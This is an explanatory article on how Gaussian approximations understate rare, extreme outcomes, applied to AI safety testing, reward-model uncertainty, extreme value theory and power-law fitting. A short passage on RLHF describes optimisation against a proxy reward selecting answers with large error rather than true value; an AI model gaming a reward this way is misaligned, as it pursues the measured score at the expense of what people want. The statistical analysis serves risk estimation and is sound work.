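# Gaussian Approximations and Tail Risk in AI Safety Estimates

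## What do a mean and a variance leave out?

A Gaussian approximation replaces a probability distribution with a normal (bell-shaped) one that has the same mean and variance. It is a common shortcut in statistics, and people who estimate the risks of AI systems use it too, for example to put error bars on safety test results or to combine several uncertain forecasts. It usually describes ordinary values well but can badly misjudge the rare, extreme values that many safety decisions depend on.

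Suppose a company tries 1,000 dangerous requests on a language model before release, and the model refuses every one. After release, users send it a billion requests of the same kind. If the true failure rate is one in a million, the model had a 99.9% chance of refusing every test request and will fail about 1,000 times after release. If the rate is one in ten thousand, it still had a 90% chance of refusing them all and will fail about 100,000 times. The test result hardly separates these two cases, so the decision to release depends on failures that did not appear in the test.

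The gap in scale is realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. Economists counted 2.6 billion daily messages on OpenAI's ChatGPT in mid-2025 (Harvard, 2025), and a year later OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Most of that traffic is harmless, but if one message in a thousand were a dangerous request, the model would face millions of them a day.

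### Distributions and their tails

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the values that an uncertain quantity X can take. X might be the loss from an accident, the score of an answer, or the year in which some capability arrives. The survival function, S(x) = P(X > x), is the probability that X exceeds x. A quantile instead gives the value for a chosen probability. For example, the 99% quantile is the value that X exceeds with probability 1%. The tail is the part of the distribution that contains its rare, extreme values.

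Quantiles let us state the problem in the opening case precisely. Jones and colleagues give each query an elicitation probability, the probability that it makes the model produce a specified behaviour, and look for the value that only one query in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-a-thousand value lies near the largest observation, but the one-in-a-million value lies outside the data and has to be extrapolated.

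The mean is the probability-weighted average of X. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as X. The mean and variance are the first two in a series of summary numbers called moments. The third is sensitive to lopsidedness and the fourth to the weight of extreme values, so an analyst who uses only the first two can miss both features.

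Tails are light or heavy, and the words need a standard of comparison. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, take the exponential distribution as the boundary. The test is to multiply the survival function by a growing exponential, e^(tx). If e^(tx) · S(x) goes to infinity for every t above 0, however small, then S(x) falls more slowly than any exponential and the distribution is heavy-tailed. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use this form of the test in their work on AI training. Nair and colleagues state it with a slightly weaker kind of limit, but the two versions agree on all of the following distributions:

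- The Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ², has a density proportional to e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²), and its tail falls faster than any exponential.
- The exponential distribution has S(x) = e^(−λx) for positive x and counts as light-tailed, because e^(tx) · S(x) shrinks whenever t is below λ.
- The lognormal describes a positive quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian, and it is heavy-tailed even though all its moments are finite.
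- The Student-t looks like a Gaussian near the centre, but its tail falls only as a power of x, roughly x^(−ν), where a large ν brings it close to the Gaussian.
- The Pareto has S(x) = (m/x)^α above a minimum value m, so that with α = 2 a tenfold larger value is a hundred times rarer.

Nair and colleagues illustrate the contrast with height and income. Heights are roughly Gaussian and incomes are closer to Pareto, so people with ten times the average income are far more common than people ten times the average height.

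A Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less has no finite variance, so no Gaussian can have the same variance. Software will still return a number, because any finite sample has a finite variance. A separate problem is that bounded quantities, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. For example, a language model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many texts, so the scores of those texts have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues call such a quantity effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Most real quantities need the same allowance because they are also bounded. The number of deaths in an accident, for instance, cannot exceed the number of people alive.

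### Shape, peaks and moments

People use "Gaussian approximation" loosely for three simplifications. One is to assume a Gaussian shape, which fixes how fast the tail falls. Another is to assume a single peak, so all the uncertainty lies around one best value. The last is to keep only the first few moments, usually the mean and variance.

A Student-t distribution has a single peak but isn't Gaussian. A mixture, which is a distribution made of several weighted components, can have two peaks even if each component is Gaussian. Reporting a mean and variance doesn't require any assumption about shape, and both numbers may be correct. The error is inferring a tail probability from them alone, because infinitely many distributions with different tails share the same mean and variance.

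An ensemble is a group of models that developers train on the same task from different random starting points, using the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose five members score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and another −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4. Both answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so these figures don't show whether the outlying score is a severe warning against the answer or strong support for it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for models that score answers, sets its confidence bounds at the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which makes them symmetric whatever the scores.

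In a deep ensemble, all three simplifications happen in one step. Each member predicts a mean and a variance, so the ensemble gives a mixture of Gaussians. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) trains five members and then replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This is moment matching, which means choosing a simple distribution whose moments equal those of the real one. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) labels the same step "Gaussian Approximation via Moment Matching". The new mean is the average of the members' means, and the new variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means.

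Suppose half the members predict 0 and half predict 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The matched Gaussian has mean 5 and variance 1 + 25 = 26. It peaks at 5, where the mixture has almost no probability. It also puts more probability above 15 than the mixture does, which shows that a Gaussian approximation can overstate tail risk.

The single-peak assumption is clearest in the Laplace approximation, a standard way to attach uncertainty to a trained neural network. The method approximates the posterior, which is the distribution over the network's weights given the data, by expanding its negative logarithm to second order around the trained weights. At a minimum the first-order term vanishes, which leaves a quadratic, and a quadratic in the exponent gives a Gaussian. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature, so the variance is small in directions where the fit worsens quickly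 and large in flat directions. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) states that the Gaussian form results from cutting the expansion short and that the true posterior may well have several peaks.

How much this matters depends on the use. *Laplace Redux* (2021) acknowledges that the method covers only one peak, but reports from its own experiments and earlier work that this may be less limiting in practice than one might think. The 2026 paper gives some support, from a test of a network with about a million weights on a dataset of concrete strength. With a version of the method that averages the loss over the data, uncertainty along just three directions in weight space was enough for 90% intervals to contain at least 90% of held-out measurements. With the standard Bayesian scaling, which sums the loss, coverage was still only about 60%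 with 50 directions. However, the procedure added directions until coverage reached 90% on those same hundred or so held-out measurements. The result is reasonable evidence about ordinary predictions, but so few measurements can reveal very little about a one-in-a-million error.

Forecasters often report a median and an interval, which are quantiles, instead of a mean and a variance. For example, a forecaster might put the median date for some capability at 2040, with an 80% interval from 2030 to 2070. If the interval leaves equal probability on each side, the forecast implies a 10% chance of a date after 2070, but it doesn't specify how that 10% is spread between 2071 and never. A reader who wants the probability of a date after 2100 must assume a shape for the distribution, and a Gaussian, a lognormal and a two-peaked mixture will give different answers.

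### The central limit theorem

The usual justification for a Gaussian shape is the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, state it for N independent quantities drawn from the same distribution, with mean μ and finite variance σ². As N grows, the distribution of √N times the difference between the sample average and μ approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². The shared distribution can have almost any shape.

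The standard error of an average is the sample standard deviation divided by √N, and the usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a model passes 900 of 1,000 independent test questions, its score of 90% has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points and an interval from 88.1% to 91.9%. Bowyer and colleagues consider this method appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but object to using it on small ones.

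The central limit theorem applies to averages. If a thousand losses each follow a Pareto distribution, neither the individual losses nor the largest of them becomes Gaussian, however accurately one estimates the mean. (Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that covers maxima and values above high thresholds.) Even for the average, the Gaussian approximation can be poor far out in the tail. The difference between the true probability and the Gaussian one shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but both probabilities are tiny there, so one can still be many times the other.

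The central limit theorem in its usual form also requires a finite variance. If the variance is infinite, sums can converge to a heavy-tailed distribution, as Nair and colleagues note in describing a generalised version of the theorem. They add that products and maxima are even more likely than sums to produce heavy tails. For products, this is because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. When many independent positive factors are multiplied, the theorem applies to that sum, so the product is approximately lognormal, which is a heavy-tailed distribution.

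### Measuring and sampling the tail

Financial risk managers summarize a tail with two standard measures. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a stated small probability, such as 1%. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, is the average loss in a stated fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Two portfolios can have the same value-at-risk and very different expected shortfalls, because value-at-risk does not depend on the size of the losses beyond the threshold.

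Formulas for these quantities exist only for convenient distributions, so analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many samples and counts or averages them. It requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, but rare events take many samples to estimate. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10% takes some 100 million. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and weighting each sample by the ratio of its true probability to its probability under that distribution. If that distribution is badly chosen, a few samples can carry nearly all the weight.

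### Reward models and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for training language models to behave in ways people prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to assign scores that fit those choices. *RewardUQ* describes the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer an answer scored d points above another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the gap is 2 points, they prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They can instead leave the language model unchanged and use best-of-N, which means generating N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

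The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Kwa and colleagues write it as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Optimising hard for U may select answers with a large X instead of a large V, so developers usually penalise the model for moving far from where it started.

KL divergence measures that movement. For a new distribution P and an original Q, it is the sum over all outputs of P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)), measured in nats. RLHF maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Restricting a model to one tenth of its original outputs by probability, while keeping their relative frequencies, moves it ln 10, about 2.3 nats. Raising the probability of a single output from one in a million to one in a thousand moves it only about 0.006 nats. That change hardly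 affects the average reward if the error on the output is modest, but it greatly increases the proxy reward, for almost no penalty, if the error is enormous.

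## How wrong can a tail estimate be when the mean and variance are right?

A Gaussian and a Student-t can have the same mean and variance and still differ by a factor of several thousand in the probability of a rare event. The t with 3 degrees of freedom (ν = 3) has variance 3, so dividing it by √3 gives it variance 1. The probability that this rescaled t exceeds k standard deviations is S(k) = 1/2 − (arctan k + k/(1 + k²))/π. The table compares S(k) with the corresponding probability for a standard Gaussian. The last column gives the highest probability possible for any distribution with this mean and variance.

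| Standard deviations above the mean | Gaussian | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.091 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0069 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 0.0016 | 0.038 |

At 1 standard deviation, the Gaussian tail probability is about 75% higher than the t distribution's. The two are equal near 2.1 standard deviations, and at 5 standard deviations the t distribution's tail probability is about 5,600 times the Gaussian's.

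Both errors have the same cause. In the t, only 0.3% of draws lie more than 5 standard deviations from the mean, on either side, but they account for a quarter of the variance. In the Gaussian, such draws account for almost none of it. Both distributions have a variance of 1, so the other 99.7% of the t's draws must lie closer together, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. Moderate deviations are therefore less common than in the Gaussian, and a Gaussian fitted to the overall variance predicts too many of them and too few extreme ones.

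A wrong shape distorts the expected size of a disaster as well as its probability. Among draws above 5, the average is 5.2 for the Gaussian and 7.6 for the t. Bouchaud and Potters, in *Theory of Financial Risk*, show that if a survival function falls as x^(−α), the average value beyond a high threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. For this t, α is 3, so the average is 1.5 times any high threshold, whereas a Gaussian draw above a high threshold is usually only slightly above it.

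### The worst case for a given mean and variance

The last column of the table comes from Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). At 5 standard deviations the bound is 1/26, or 3.8%, more than 130,000 times the Gaussian probability.

Zhao, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information*, give the distribution that reaches Cantelli's limit. It has only two possible values. For k = 5, one is 5 standard deviations above the mean, with probability 1/26, and the other is 0.2 standard deviations below it, with probability 25/26. Every yes-or-no failure has the same form. If a system fails in one case in 1,000, and we count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, the mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.0316.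 A failure is then 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, and Cantelli's limit at that distance is exactly one in 1,000.

The limit is lower if we know something about the distribution's shape. For symmetric distributions, Zhao and colleagues give 1/(2k²), which is 2% at 5 standard deviations. If the distribution also has a single peak, Gauss's inequality lowers the limit to 2/(9k²), or 0.9%. Even a symmetric, single-peaked distribution can have about 31,000 times the Gaussian's probability beyond 5 standard deviations.

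The gap looks smaller when the estimate is of a loss rather than a probability. The 1% value-at-risk can be at most 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, against 2.33 for a Gaussian. The ratio of about 4.3 is slightly above the range of 3 to 4 that *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) gives as typical, and it grows quickly for rarer events. For a one-in-a-million loss, the worst case is 1,000 standard deviations above the mean, against 4.75 for a Gaussian.

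The mean and variance are still useful for safety work. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use them to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. To keep the probability of exceeding a cost limit below a small value ε, they require the limit to be at least √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations above the average cost. For ε = 1%, that is the same 9.95 as above. Every trial run contributes to the estimated mean and variance, whereas a direct count of violations depends on a handful of runs and becomes unstable when violations are rare. In their three test environments, this was the only method that reliably met the constraint, and they note that a Gaussian tail underestimated the risk there. However, the rule also rejects some safe behaviour.

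### A rare component inside an ordinary variance

A distribution without a power-law tail can mislead in the same way. Suppose 999 draws in 1,000 come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.95, and one in 1,000 comes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, both centred on 0. The overall variance is 0.999 × 0.90 + 0.001 × 100, or about 1. A draw from the wide component exceeds 5 with probability 31%, so the mixture exceeds 5 with probability 0.00031, about 1,100 times the probability under a single Gaussian with the same variance. At 3 standard deviations, the mixture's probability is 0.0012, slightly below the Gaussian's 0.00135, so a check at that level would suggest that the Gaussian is accurate and even slightly overestimates the tail.

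This mixture is light-tailed by the usual definition, because far enough out its density falls like that of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. But the definition describes only the limit as x goes to infinity, so it doesn't determine how much probability lies at distances that matter in practice.

Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean divided by the square of the variance, does distinguish the two. It is 3 for every Gaussian and about 32 for this mixture. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives the one-in-1,000 component all of the variance, which raises the kurtosis to 3,000. But an analyst can only estimate kurtosis from a sample, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no draws from the rare component. In that case the data are a sample from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.95, so no test of fit can detect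 the rare component.

### When the variance itself is uncertain

Tails also thicken when every draw is Gaussian but the variance is unknown, because a forecast then has to average over the possible variances. Suppose the variance is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.75, for an average of 1. A value above 5 is practically impossible with the smaller variance and has a probability of about 0.00008 with the larger one. The average probability is about 0.00004, which is about 140 times the probability when the variance is exactly 1.

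Uncertainty about the standard deviation makes extreme outcomes more likely. Far from the mean, probability rises at an increasing rate as the standard deviation grows, so a high guess adds more probability than an equally distant low guess removes. Taleb calculates that slight variation in a Gaussian's standard deviation raises the density within 0.66 standard deviations of the mean and beyond 2.13, and lowers it in between. He takes 2.13 standard deviations as the start of the tail.

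The averaging can be done exactly if the precision τ = 1/σ² has a gamma distribution, which is a standard choice for describing the uncertainty. Its density is proportional to τ^(ν/2 − 1) · e^(−τνs²/2), where s is an estimate of the standard deviation and ν reflects the amount of evidence behind it. For a given τ and a mean of 0, the Gaussian density at x is proportional to τ^(1/2) · e^(−τx²/2). Multiplying the two and integrating over τ gives a density proportional to (1 + x²/(νs²))^(−(ν+1)/2), which is a Student-t with ν degrees of freedom.

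With n observations and no other information about the mean or variance, ν is n − 1, and uncertainty about the mean widens the scale by a factor of √(1 + 1/n). The probability that the next draw lands more than 5 sample standard deviations above the sample mean is then about 1 in 100 after 4 observations, 1 in 2,000 after 10, and 1 in 700,000 after 100. With a known mean and variance, it would be 1 in 3.5 million. The economist Martin Weitzman based an argument about climate catastrophe on this thickening of the tail.

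The thickness of the tail depends on how much probability the forecaster gives to very large variances. The gamma distribution for τ gives them enough to produce a power law. Bouchaud and Potters show that if the standard deviation itself has a Gaussian tail, the resulting distribution falls about as fast as an exponential. If the forecaster can put a firm upper limit on the standard deviation, the far tail again falls as fast as a Gaussian. In every case, a varying variance raises the kurtosis above 3.

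### The largest of many draws

A test of n cases reveals nothing beyond the largest value among them. We can estimate that value by setting the survival function, P(X > x), equal to 1/n and solving for x. Bouchaud and Potters note that the actual maximum exceeds this estimate with a probability of about 63%. For a Gaussian, the estimate grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n), while for a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail exponent α it is m · n^(1/α), which grows as a power of n.

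The sub-Weibull family covers the range between them. A quantity X is sub-Weibull with parameter θ if P(|X| ≥ t) is at most 2e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. Tails are no heavier than Gaussian when θ is 2 and no heavier than exponential when θ is 1, while values below 1 allow heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for θ below 1 the expected maximum of n such quantities grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), a rate already known for θ of 1 or more. The bound holds even if the draws are dependent, and independent draws from a Weibull distribution reach it. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019) uses the inverse of this θ, so its Gaussian case is 1/2.

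The next table gives the typical maximum for a test of 1,000 cases and for a deployment with a billion.

| Distribution | Growth | n = 1,000 | n = 1 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | √(log n) | 3.1 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | log n | 6.9 | 20.7 | 3 |
| Weibull, θ = 1/2 | (log n)² | 48 | 429 | 9 |
| Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, variance 1 | n^(1/3) | 5.9 | 596 | 100 |
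| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | n^(1/2) | 32 | 31,600 | 1,000 |

Suppose a developer scores the harm done in 1,000 test cases and builds safeguards that can cope with twice the largest score. If the scores are Gaussian, a billion uses will exceed that limit 0.3 times on average, so the safeguards will probably never fail. If the scores follow the t distribution, the safeguards will fail about 128,000 times. The test contains only a few values from the tail, so it is hard to tell from the data which distribution applies. Jones and colleagues rely on this kind of extrapolation in their forecasts for language models. The improvements they say remain to be made include testing how well the extreme-value distribution fits and adding uncertainty estimates.

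### Sums and averages

As more terms are added, the central limit theorem brings the distribution of a sum or average close to a Gaussian first near the centre and only later further out. One extremely large term is enough to make a sum of many heavy-tailed terms extremely large, and with N terms the chance of that is about N times the chance for a single draw. *Tails of probability density for sums of random independent variables* uses this to explain why the sum keeps a heavy tail. The probability of an extremely large sum can't be smaller than the contribution from one huge term, and far enough out the Gaussian falls below that contribution.

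Adding more terms to a sum only slowly widens the range where the Gaussian is accurate. Bouchaud and Potters conclude that for t-distributed terms with 3 degrees of freedom, even a sum of a million terms is acceptably Gaussian only up to 3 or 4 standard deviations. The Gaussian tail probability is off by about 1% at 3 standard deviations, but at 5 the true probability is about nine times the Gaussian one.

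The Gaussian approximation also misestimates the tails for sums of light-tailed terms, though less severely. The sum of 100 independent exponential quantities is about 20 times as likely as a Gaussian to land more than 5 standard deviations above its mean, and about 1/900 as likely to land that far below it, because the skewness of the individual terms persists in the sum. According to Bouchaud and Potters, the range over which the Gaussian fits well, measured in standard deviations, grows as N^(1/6) for a sum of N skewed terms of this kind, so doubling the range takes 64 times as many terms. For power-law terms with a finite variance, it grows only as √(log N).

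Müller (2018), in *Refining the Central Limit Theorem Approximation via Extreme Value Theory*, proposes modeling the few largest terms with extreme value theory and applying the Gaussian only to the rest. For Pareto terms whose variance is barely finite, the error of this combination shrinks much faster than the plain Gaussian's.

If the variance is infinite, the distribution of a sum can move closer to a Gaussian as the number of terms grows, and only later move away. Dorofeeva, Korolev and Zeifman (2020) study this effect, which appears in computer simulations, in *Bounds for the accuracy of invalid normal approximation*. An analyst who checks the fit at a moderate sample size may therefore wrongly expect it to keep improving.

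The theorem also applies only if the terms are independent, or nearly so. Consider 1,000 copies of a model, each of which fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the number of copies that fail each day averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, and its distribution is roughly Gaussian. If a shared flaw makes all the copies fail on the same days, the number is either 0 or 1,000. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 100, and adding more copies doesn't bring the distribution closer to a Gaussian.

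Weaker dependence slows the convergence but doesn't stop it. Bouchaud and Potters describe a series in which the terms are uncorrelated but calm and turbulent periods persist, as in financial markets. For a sum of N independent terms, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) falls as 1/N. If the correlation between the variances at two times falls only as one over the square root of the time between them, the excess falls as 1/√N. Ten thousand terms then reduce it by a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000. If correlations between the terms themselves fade this slowly, the variance of the sum grows faster than N, and the usual standard error is too small even for ordinary deviations.

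### Where the Gaussian errs on the side of caution

At moderate thresholds, a Gaussian with the right variance often overstates the risk. A draw has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.64 standard deviations under the Gaussian and 1.36 under the t with 3 degrees of freedom, so a safety margin based on the Gaussian is a fifth wider than it needs to be. At 1%, the values are 2.33 and 2.62, so the Gaussian margin is slightly too narrow. The difference becomes large only for much rarer events, such as those with a probability of one in a million, where the values are 4.75 and about 60. Someone planning for the worst day in a month can use the Gaussian with little worry, even if the true distribution is this heavy-tailed.

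For a bounded quantity, a Gaussian can overestimate the tail probability at every high threshold. If a quantity is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range, it never lies more than 1.73 standard deviations from its mean, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts 8% of its probability outside that range. Analysts who know the range can also improve on Cantelli's limit. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) credits De Schepper and Heijnen with the best possible limit for a known mean, variance and range.

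A bound gives this protection only if it lies within a few standard deviations of the mean. The yes-or-no failure with a rate of one in 1,000 has an upper bound of 1, but that bound is 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put the probability of failure at almost zero.

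## Can data show how heavy a tail is?

Data can show how heavy a tail is within the range they cover, but they are a poor guide beyond it. Analysts usually plot the largest observations, then estimate a tail exponent, then extrapolate.

### Plots of the largest values

A normal probability plot sets the sorted data against the values that a Gaussian sample of the same size would typically contain. Gaussian data lie close to a straight line. If both tails are heavy, the points rise above the line at the right-hand end and fall below it at the left. The end points vary widely from sample to sample. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) describes how to allow for this by drawing many artificial samples from the fitted distribution, refitting the distribution to each one, and seeing how far the points stray by chance.

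A log-survival plot shows the fraction of the sample above each value, on a logarithmic scale. Exponential data give a straight line, Gaussian data bend downward, and heavy-tailed data flatten out. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic too, a Pareto distribution gives a straight line with slope −α. Many claims of power-law tails began with such a line, but a roughly straight line is weak evidence. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight. A fitted line can also give the wrong exponent. For 10,000 draws from a density proportional to x^(−2.5), a line fitted to the logarithm of the histogram gave an exponent of 1.39, with a stated error of only 0.05. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave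 2.50.

A mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold v, the average amount by which the values above v exceed it. As v increases, this average stays constant for an exponential distribution, falls for a Gaussian, and rises in a straight line with slope 1/(α − 1) for a Pareto. At the right-hand end of the plot, each average is calculated from only a few values, so one large observation can change the slope.

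### The Hill estimator

If X follows a Pareto distribution above u, then ln(X/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator therefore averages these logarithms over the k largest observations:

H = (1/k) · Σ ln(Xᵢ/u)

Here u is the next largest observation, and 1/H is the estimate of α.

Suppose the six largest losses in a test of 1,000 cases are 40, 20, 15, 12, 11 and 10. With u = 10 and k = 5, the logarithms of the five larger losses divided by u are 1.39, 0.69, 0.41, 0.18 and 0.10. Their average, H, is 0.55, so the estimate of α, which is 1/H, is 1.8. The standard error of H is about H/√k, or 0.25, which gives a 95% interval for H from 0.07 to 1.04. The corresponding values of α range from about 15 down to just below 1, where even the mean is infinite.

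The uncertainty grows when we extrapolate. The standard formula for the value exceeded with probability p is u · (k/(np))^H, which puts the one-in-a-million loss at about 1,100. The two ends of the interval for H put it at 18 and 68,000. (The test has already produced a loss of 40, so the lower figure is hardly credible. A Gaussian interval is itself crude with five points.)

The Hill estimate also depends on where zero is set on the scale. Adding 100 to every loss in the example changes the estimate of α from 1.8 to 12.5. This matters for quantities without a natural zero, such as the scores of a reward model, where only differences affect the predicted preferences. H is also always positive, so the method returns a power-law exponent even for data from a Gaussian or a bounded distribution. A partial check is to plot H against the number of observations used and look for a flat stretch,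 but on real data the curve is often too jagged to show one.

| Diagnostic | Gaussian | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal probability plot, right-hand end | Straight | Curves upward | Curves upward | Curves upward steeply |
| Log-survival plot, ordinary horizontal axis | Bends downward | Straight | Flattens out | Flattens out |
| Mean-excess plot | Falls | Flat | Rises, slightly bent | Rises in a straight line |
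| Hill estimate as the threshold rises | Drifts towards 0 | Drifts towards 0 | Drifts very slowly towards 0 | Settles at 1/α |

The lognormal and the Pareto columns are hard to tell apart in practice, because the differences lie in slight curvature where observations are few.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory narrows the range of possible tails. Take the largest of n independent draws, subtract a constant and divide by another, with both constants chosen to suit n. If the result approaches a limiting distribution that isn't a single point, the limit has the form exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), or exp(−e^(−x)) when ξ is 0. The number ξ is the extreme value index, and its sign separates three families:

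- **Fréchet (ξ above 0).** The tail falls roughly as a power law with α = 1/ξ. The Pareto and the Student-t belong here.
- **Gumbel (ξ equal to 0).** This family takes in the Gaussian, the exponential and the lognormal.
- **Weibull (ξ below 0).** The quantity has an upper bound. For a uniform distribution, ξ is −1.

Despite sharing a name with the Weibull family, the ordinary Weibull distribution has no upper bound, and its maxima follow the Gumbel family. The Gumbel family includes both light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions, as *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018) points out, so an estimate of ξ near 0 does not establish a light tail.

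The same theory describes all the values above a high threshold u, which makes better use of the data than the maximum alone. The amount by which they exceed u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ depends on the threshold, and the right-hand side becomes e^(−x/σ) when ξ is 0. The mean excess of this distribution is a linear function of the threshold. *When does the mean excess plot look linear?* (2010) concludes that, under some extra assumptions, no other family has that property. A straight mean-excess plot is therefore a reason to fit a generalised Pareto distribution.

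At the thresholds people use, the best-fitting ξ can differ from its limit. Belzile and Davison give a formula for this local value. For a Gaussian, at the level that one draw in 1,000 exceeds, it is about −0.08, which would imply an upper bound that doesn't exist. For a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.21 at the corresponding level, which looks like a power law with α near 5. The resulting extrapolation error can be modest. Extrapolating from these levels to the one-in-a-billion value, with the exact local values of ξ and σ, gives 5.5 instead of 6.0 for the Gaussian and about 580 instead of 400 for the lognormal. In practice, the larger error comes from having to estimate ξ and σ.

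### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold biases the estimate of ξ because it includes ordinary values that don't follow the limiting form, while a high threshold makes the estimate noisy because it leaves few values. With maximum likelihood, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k values above the threshold. If the estimate is 0 and k is 100, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, which includes both a distribution with an upper bound and a power law with α = 5. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many values above the threshold.

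Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose the threshold and try most of them on 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padova, recorded between 1878 and 2016. They estimate the 100-year level, which the wettest day of a year has a 1% chance of exceeding. The generalised Pareto fits, with thresholds from about 14 to 53 mm, give estimates between 108 and 125 mm. The other methods, nearly all based on the Hill estimator, give estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The estimate of 48 mm can't be right, because 34 days in the record were wetter than 53 mm.

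The generalised Pareto fits agree reassuringly on the 100-year level, but estimating that level from a record of 139 summers requires almost no extrapolation. Their estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, and extending the two fits with those values to a 10,000-year level gives roughly 210 and 400 mm. Belzile and Davison found no procedure that worked best across all their simulations, and they doubt that a correct threshold usually exists, since most distributions change gradually from ordinary values to tail.

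### The dispute over power laws

Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, including war deaths, blackouts, earthquakes and city populations. They assumed a power law only above a threshold, and chose the threshold that minimised the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. They then generated artificial data sets from the fitted power law, and rejected the power law if 10% or fewer of these had a worse fit than the real data. They also compared the power law's likelihood with those of a lognormal, an exponential and other alternatives.

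Seventeen of the 24 data sets passed the first test. The seven failures included earthquakes, forest fires and personal wealth. Passing meant only that a power law was plausible. A power law fit well with no serious competitor in just one case, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. The tests excluded a lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files downloaded from the web.

These results don't mean that the tails were light, since the tests excluded an exponential in all but three cases. For almost a dozen data sets, however, the tests favoured a power law with an exponential cut-off over a pure power law. A distribution with such a cut-off is light-tailed because the exponential factor eventually dominates, even if the distribution resembles a power law over most of the observed range.

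Distributions that fit the data equally well can give very different probabilities when extrapolated. One example is the power law and the lognormal from the 100-value samples above, both restricted to values over 15. At 1,000 times that minimum, the power law's exceedance probability is about twice the lognormal's. At 100,000 times the minimum, it is about 2,000 times as high. When the data can't distinguish between forms, Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a mechanism that favours one of them. For example, if a loss is a product of many independent factors, there is a reason to expect a lognormal.

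Researchers came to disagree more sharply about networks, where the quantity of interest is the number of links at each node. Many believed that these counts typically follow a power law, which makes a network "scale-free". In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) applied similar tests to 927 network data sets and found the strongest level of evidence for scale-free structure in 4% and the weakest in 52%. The published version (Broido and Clauset, 2019) adds that a lognormal fits most of the networks as well as a power law or better.

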